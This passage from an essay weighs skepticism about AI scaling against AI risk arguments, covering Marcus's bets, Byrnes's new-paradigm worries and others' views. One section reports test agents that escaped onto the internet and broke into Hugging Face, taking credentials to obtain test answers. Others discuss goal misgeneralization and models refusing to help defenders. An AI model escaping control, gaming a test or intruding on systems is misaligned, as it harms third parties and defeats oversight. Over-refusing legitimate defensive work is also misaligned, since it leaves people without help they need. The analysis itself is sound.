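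Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning fit the original premise because both are general methods that use more computation, but tools don't fit it. Kaplan's law covered only training, so it didn't predict that letting a model write for longer would help it reason. An advocate who now says that scale was always meant to include all three is doing what Alexander accuses Marcus of.

Alexander's own forecasts are less open to criticism. In 2022 he gave a 90% chance that the first widely accepted general intelligence would be descended from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, but only a 40% chance that it would need no further big change in approach. He also gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning, perhaps matching a ten-year-old. These forecasts easily allowed for reasoning models, and they could still prove wrong.

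### The AAAI survey

Skeptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. About two-thirds of its 475 respondents came from universities and about a fifth from corporate research. Seventy-six percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield general intelligence.

The result shows that doubts about scale were common among researchers rather than confined to a few critics. But the respondents chose to take part, so the percentage may not be accurate for the whole field. The wording is also ambiguous. Someone who took the current approach to mean GPT-4 might have answered differently from someone who took it to mean reasoning models with tools. The question also gave no date, so the answers don't show how soon these researchers expected general intelligence by other means.

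### The bet that runs to the end of 2027

Marcus made a more precise commitment at the end of 2024, in a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left his policy job at OpenAI. The bet covers ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; if he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. The bet makes financial sense for Brundage only if his chance of winning is more than 20/22, or about 91%.

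Seven of the tasks are:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists, and summarize it without inventing anything
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without obvious falsehoods
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
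- turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

Most of this list follows challenges Marcus had already set, rather than new ones invented to keep ahead of the models. The film, the novel and the games resemble tests in his 2018 paper. The code and the proofs come from a $100,000 bet about 2029 that he offered Musk in 2022, which Musk didn't accept.

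The three prizes raise the standard a great deal. Brundage needs eight tasks to win, and only seven don't involve a prize, so he can't win without at least one of the three. Most people never write a book worthy of a Pulitzer, and no one concludes that they lack common sense. If Marcus wins because AI completes only seven tasks, he will have shown that predictions of superhuman AI by 2027 were too optimistic, but his older objections about everyday reasoning will have held up badly.

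The bet is still open. Astra's results suggest that the video game task is within reach, though ARC Prize's small grid games are much simpler than most commercial video games.

### Capability and profit

Marcus also predicted in February 2025 that many AI companies would probably never earn back what they had invested, and told readers to expect a major correction, "possibly soon". After GPT-5 was released, he wrote that OpenAI's valuation would fall in a rational world, and wondered whether the company could sustain a valuation of $300 billion to $500 billion. Two months later, a sale of employees' shares valued it at $500 billion.

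Marcus often presents the two kinds of prediction together. In his late 2025 post on the death of "scale is all you need", he cited as evidence a study in which 95% of companies saw little return from generative AI. Unreliable models could explain that result, but so could companies using good models for the wrong jobs.

Some of his financial arguments don't depend on the models being limited. He wrote that every developer knows roughly the same recipe, which leads to a price war. That would hold even if the recipe produced excellent models, and customers might then get most of the benefit while investors lost money. A crash in AI shares would therefore support his claims about investors without showing that scaling had failed, and rising share prices don't show that the models can reason.

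## Why doubting scale does not settle the question of AI risk

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander says he thinks general intelligence could require a new paradigm without being too far off to worry about. He is responding to some people who doubt scaling and conclude that AI isn't very dangerous. They reason that language models can never become a general intelligence, so building one will take a new paradigm and must be a distant concern.

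Written out, the argument needs several more premises:

1. Scaling up language models won't produce general intelligence.
2. Only a general intelligence could do great harm.
3. A system's weaknesses make it less dangerous, not more.
4. No other method will produce general intelligence soon.
5. So the danger from AI is small or distant.

The disputes about grammar, meaning and puzzles bear mainly on the first line, and only some kinds of skepticism support it. A network can break into a computer even if studying it teaches us nothing about how children learn language. The claim that networks learn inefficiently also offers little reassurance, because developers have already supplied the trillions of words. If larger networks also need symbols or search, developers can add them, as they did with code interpreters.

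### Unreliable systems in wide use

Gary Marcus doubts that scaling is enough, but he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. In May 2023 he testified before a U.S. Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI. He compared the new chatbots to bulls in a china shop and described one that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. He wanted a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before companies could release such systems to huge numbers of people.

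In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus calls the risk from unreliable AI systems "MAI risk", for mediocre AI. The danger depends on how many people use a system and what it has access to. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in a million answers. If it answers 100 million medical questions a day, it gives 100 dangerous answers a day. Making it twice as reliable won't reduce that number if people then trust it enough to ask three times as many questions.

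Access matters more now that models can act as agents that use tools. In a passage quoted in *Mama, don't let your kids grow up to be Vibe Coders!* (2025), Marcus and Nathan Hamiel warn that language models and coding agents give attackers many more ways into a system. They think the best defense is to avoid coding agents entirely, but doubt that many developers will do so.

This is a good argument that AI can do widespread harm without being very intelligent, but not that it might wipe out humanity. Marcus has kept the two claims apart. He told the Taipei Times (2023) that he wasn't "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete enough, though he didn't rule it out. His *AI risks, short-term and long* reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton still disagree about the technology but agree that it carries serious long-term risks as well as immediate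 ones. He advised "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, his response to the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A system can also be dangerous because it is very good at one thing, such as breaking into computers. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI then found that the break-in came from its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. It had been testing them on a set of hacking problems, with their usual refusals reduced, and the agents had got out onto the internet. Ingram reports in *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* that OpenAI described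 the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

The agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had carried out thousands of actions, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own models were responsible.

GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but that score was a very poor measure of how much harm the model could do. The comparison isn't perfect, because the research model also took part in the break-in and may have carried out most of it. One break-in also doesn't show that narrow skill could cause a catastrophe. But it refutes the idea that a system must match people at everything before it can escape its developer's control.

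Some critics doubted OpenAI's account of what the attack meant. In The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* (2026), an AI researcher recalled that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too risky to release in 2019, and that Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. On this view, warnings about danger advertise how powerful the models are. The researcher also expects computer systems to become more secure if defenders have AI as good as the attackers'. That may be right in the long run, but Hugging Face didn't have such AI that week. The leading American models refused to help analyze the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used a Chinese model.

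The tone gives reasonable grounds to suspect marketing, but marketing doesn't explain the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible. Altman also said that OpenAI had paused training afterward, and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that this is an expensive way to get publicity.

Casey Newton collected two other objections from readers in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. (He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) One was that a statistical system has no intentions, and the other was that the models were only imitating hacker stories in their training data. Both resemble Emily Bender's argument that language models don't mean anything by what they write. Even if both objections are correct, an intruder still got into Hugging Face. Newton replies that a company under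 attack has little reason to care whether the attacker is sentient or where it got the idea.

Marcus took a middle position on a different warning that September. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, had written a post saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Forlini (2026) says the post drew over 150 million views. As quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Marcus said that Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but called his account of the two companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". He also complained that most insiders who predict extinction know little about the fields they expect it to come from. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to insiders who are sure that nothing will go wrong.

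### Good behavior outside its training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and stay within their instructions. If networks often fail on combinations that weren't in their training data, as the tests with invented languages suggest, this training may also fail in unfamiliar situations. It sometimes fails when a dangerous request merely contains a misspelling.

Some of what a network has learned can fail while the rest still works, so a skeptic can't assume that a system outside its training will be too confused to do much damage. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment with CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the network kept its skill at avoiding obstacles but not the goal its designers intended,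 and it often ran past the coin to the end.

This should make anyone who doubts that networks generalize well more concerned about systems already in use. It's less of a problem for someone who thinks newer models generalize much better, since the models' good behavior may then generalize too. The Hugging Face attack isn't a clean test of either view, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals.

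### A different method

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, is as firm a skeptic about language models as Marcus. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he writes that these models won't reach superintelligence with more data, reinforcement learning, better tools or anything else, "not soon, not ever". He is also far more afraid of AI than most people who study its risks.

His reason is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it was able to invent farming and rockets. He infers that there is a fairly simple learning method that nobody has found yet, and that language models make up for lacking it with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. He expects the new method to need very little of either:

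| | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Hardware needed to train a system to human level | About one gaming graphics card |
| Research needed to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
| Time until it happens | Probably 5 to 25 years |

If he's right, the world will already be full of suitable chips, and governments that watch only the giant data centers will miss it. He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers trying to replace those models with something more powerful.

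One objection is that someone would have found such a method by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes answers that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remained unproved despite a $1 million prize. These examples show that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, but not that this method exists in the form he describes. The brain proves that some physical system can learn as people do, but the claim that a copy would run on one graphics card is a guess based on his own theory of what the brain computes, and he says nobody knows how the cortex works. His shortest estimates therefore deserve much less confidence than his general point.

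Alexander makes a more modest version of the argument on Astral Codex Ten. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for t years will probably last about as long again. In one common form:

chance of waiting more than s further years = t ÷ (t + s)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance that an equally important advance takes more than three further years is 9 ÷ (9 + 3), or 75%, so the chance that it comes sooner is 25%. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but Alexander says that developers spent most of that time building computing power, which they now have.

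The rule is crude, and it estimates when the next big advance will come, not whether that advance will be the one general intelligence needs. The real chance should therefore be lower than 25%. Still, anyone who calls the danger distant has to argue that the chance is very low, and the failures of language models are not evidence of that. In an online exchange, another writer pointed out that AI progress had stalled for decades before and might do so again. Byrnes agreed that there's "no guarantee" it will continue, but said that a guarantee is the wrong threshold for deciding whether to prepare.

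Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has described language models as only one piece of the puzzle of general intelligence. In July 2023 he told the Senate that he studies how people can keep power "forever" over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). That question arises however engineers build such entities, so his doubts about language models affect only when he expects the problem to arise.

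### Skeptics who think extreme risk is overstated

Other skeptics do think that talk of extinction is exaggerated, but their best reasons don't depend on the limits of scale.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects machines to surpass people eventually, but not through larger language models. He argues that intelligence doesn't give a machine a wish to take over, and that engineers can design systems that pursue only the goals they are given, within fixed limits. He expects safety to improve along with the technology, as it did with jet engines. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did damage while pursuing a narrow task, with no apparent wish for power, so the absence of such a wish isn't much protection. But LeCun also considers language models hard to control, and would count the attack as a reason to build something else. His argument depends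 on engineers being able to specify the right goals and limits for a system more intelligent than they are, and nobody has shown that they can.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna regard predictions of doom as another form of hype. They think these predictions make AI products seem more powerful than they are and draw attention away from people AI already harms, such as badly paid data workers and people treated unfairly because of automated decisions. This is a reasonable argument about what deserves attention, but it isn't evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Julian Togelius, another skeptic of general intelligence, says in NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA* that the greater risk is less dramatic. He worries about a society that hands over so much thinking that it leaves "very little room for human excellence".

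Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most detailed case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that people will have time to respond because a new method changes the world only after people have turned it into products and reorganized their work around it, which took decades with electricity. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do, and recommend familiar precautions such as monitoring and limited access.

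Byrnes replies that this gets future AI wrong. People can learn a new job without anyone redesigning their brains, and he expects the same of a true general intelligence. If such a system arrived, the comparison with electricity would no longer hold. Until then, Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits much of the evidence, including many companies' slow progress in making money from AI. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because no industry had to adopt the agents before they caused trouble. But the failures there were largely in containment and monitoring, the precautions Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

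### Hofstadter's change of mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had been one of the best-known critics of language models. In 2022 he reported that GPT-3, asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, answered October 2016. A year later he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity.

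He explained part of the change in an interview with Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*. In the 1960s he had written a program that produced random grammatical sentences. He decided its words meant nothing because, unlike his own, they didn't track anything in the world. By 2023 he thought chatbots' words tracked the world well enough, most of the time, to count as meaningful. He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, and that ideas implied some thinking. He still noticed absurd mistakes, such as a "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (when n is 1, the number is 4).

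Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind about deep learning frightened him. He said it depressed him more than anything had for a very long time, and he imagined machines as far beyond people as people are beyond cockroaches, according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth*. He had voiced similar fears in private since at least 2014, according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, so the change was less sudden than it looked.

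Douglas Hofstadter's alarm isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, and his new argument moves rather quickly from meaning to thinking. But his case shows how fragile reassurance can be when it depends on what a kind of network can't do. He had believed that deep thought couldn't come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and he said his surprise showed he had been naive. The same surprise wouldn't undermine Yann LeCun's reasons for calm, right or wrong, because LeCun already expects machines to think.
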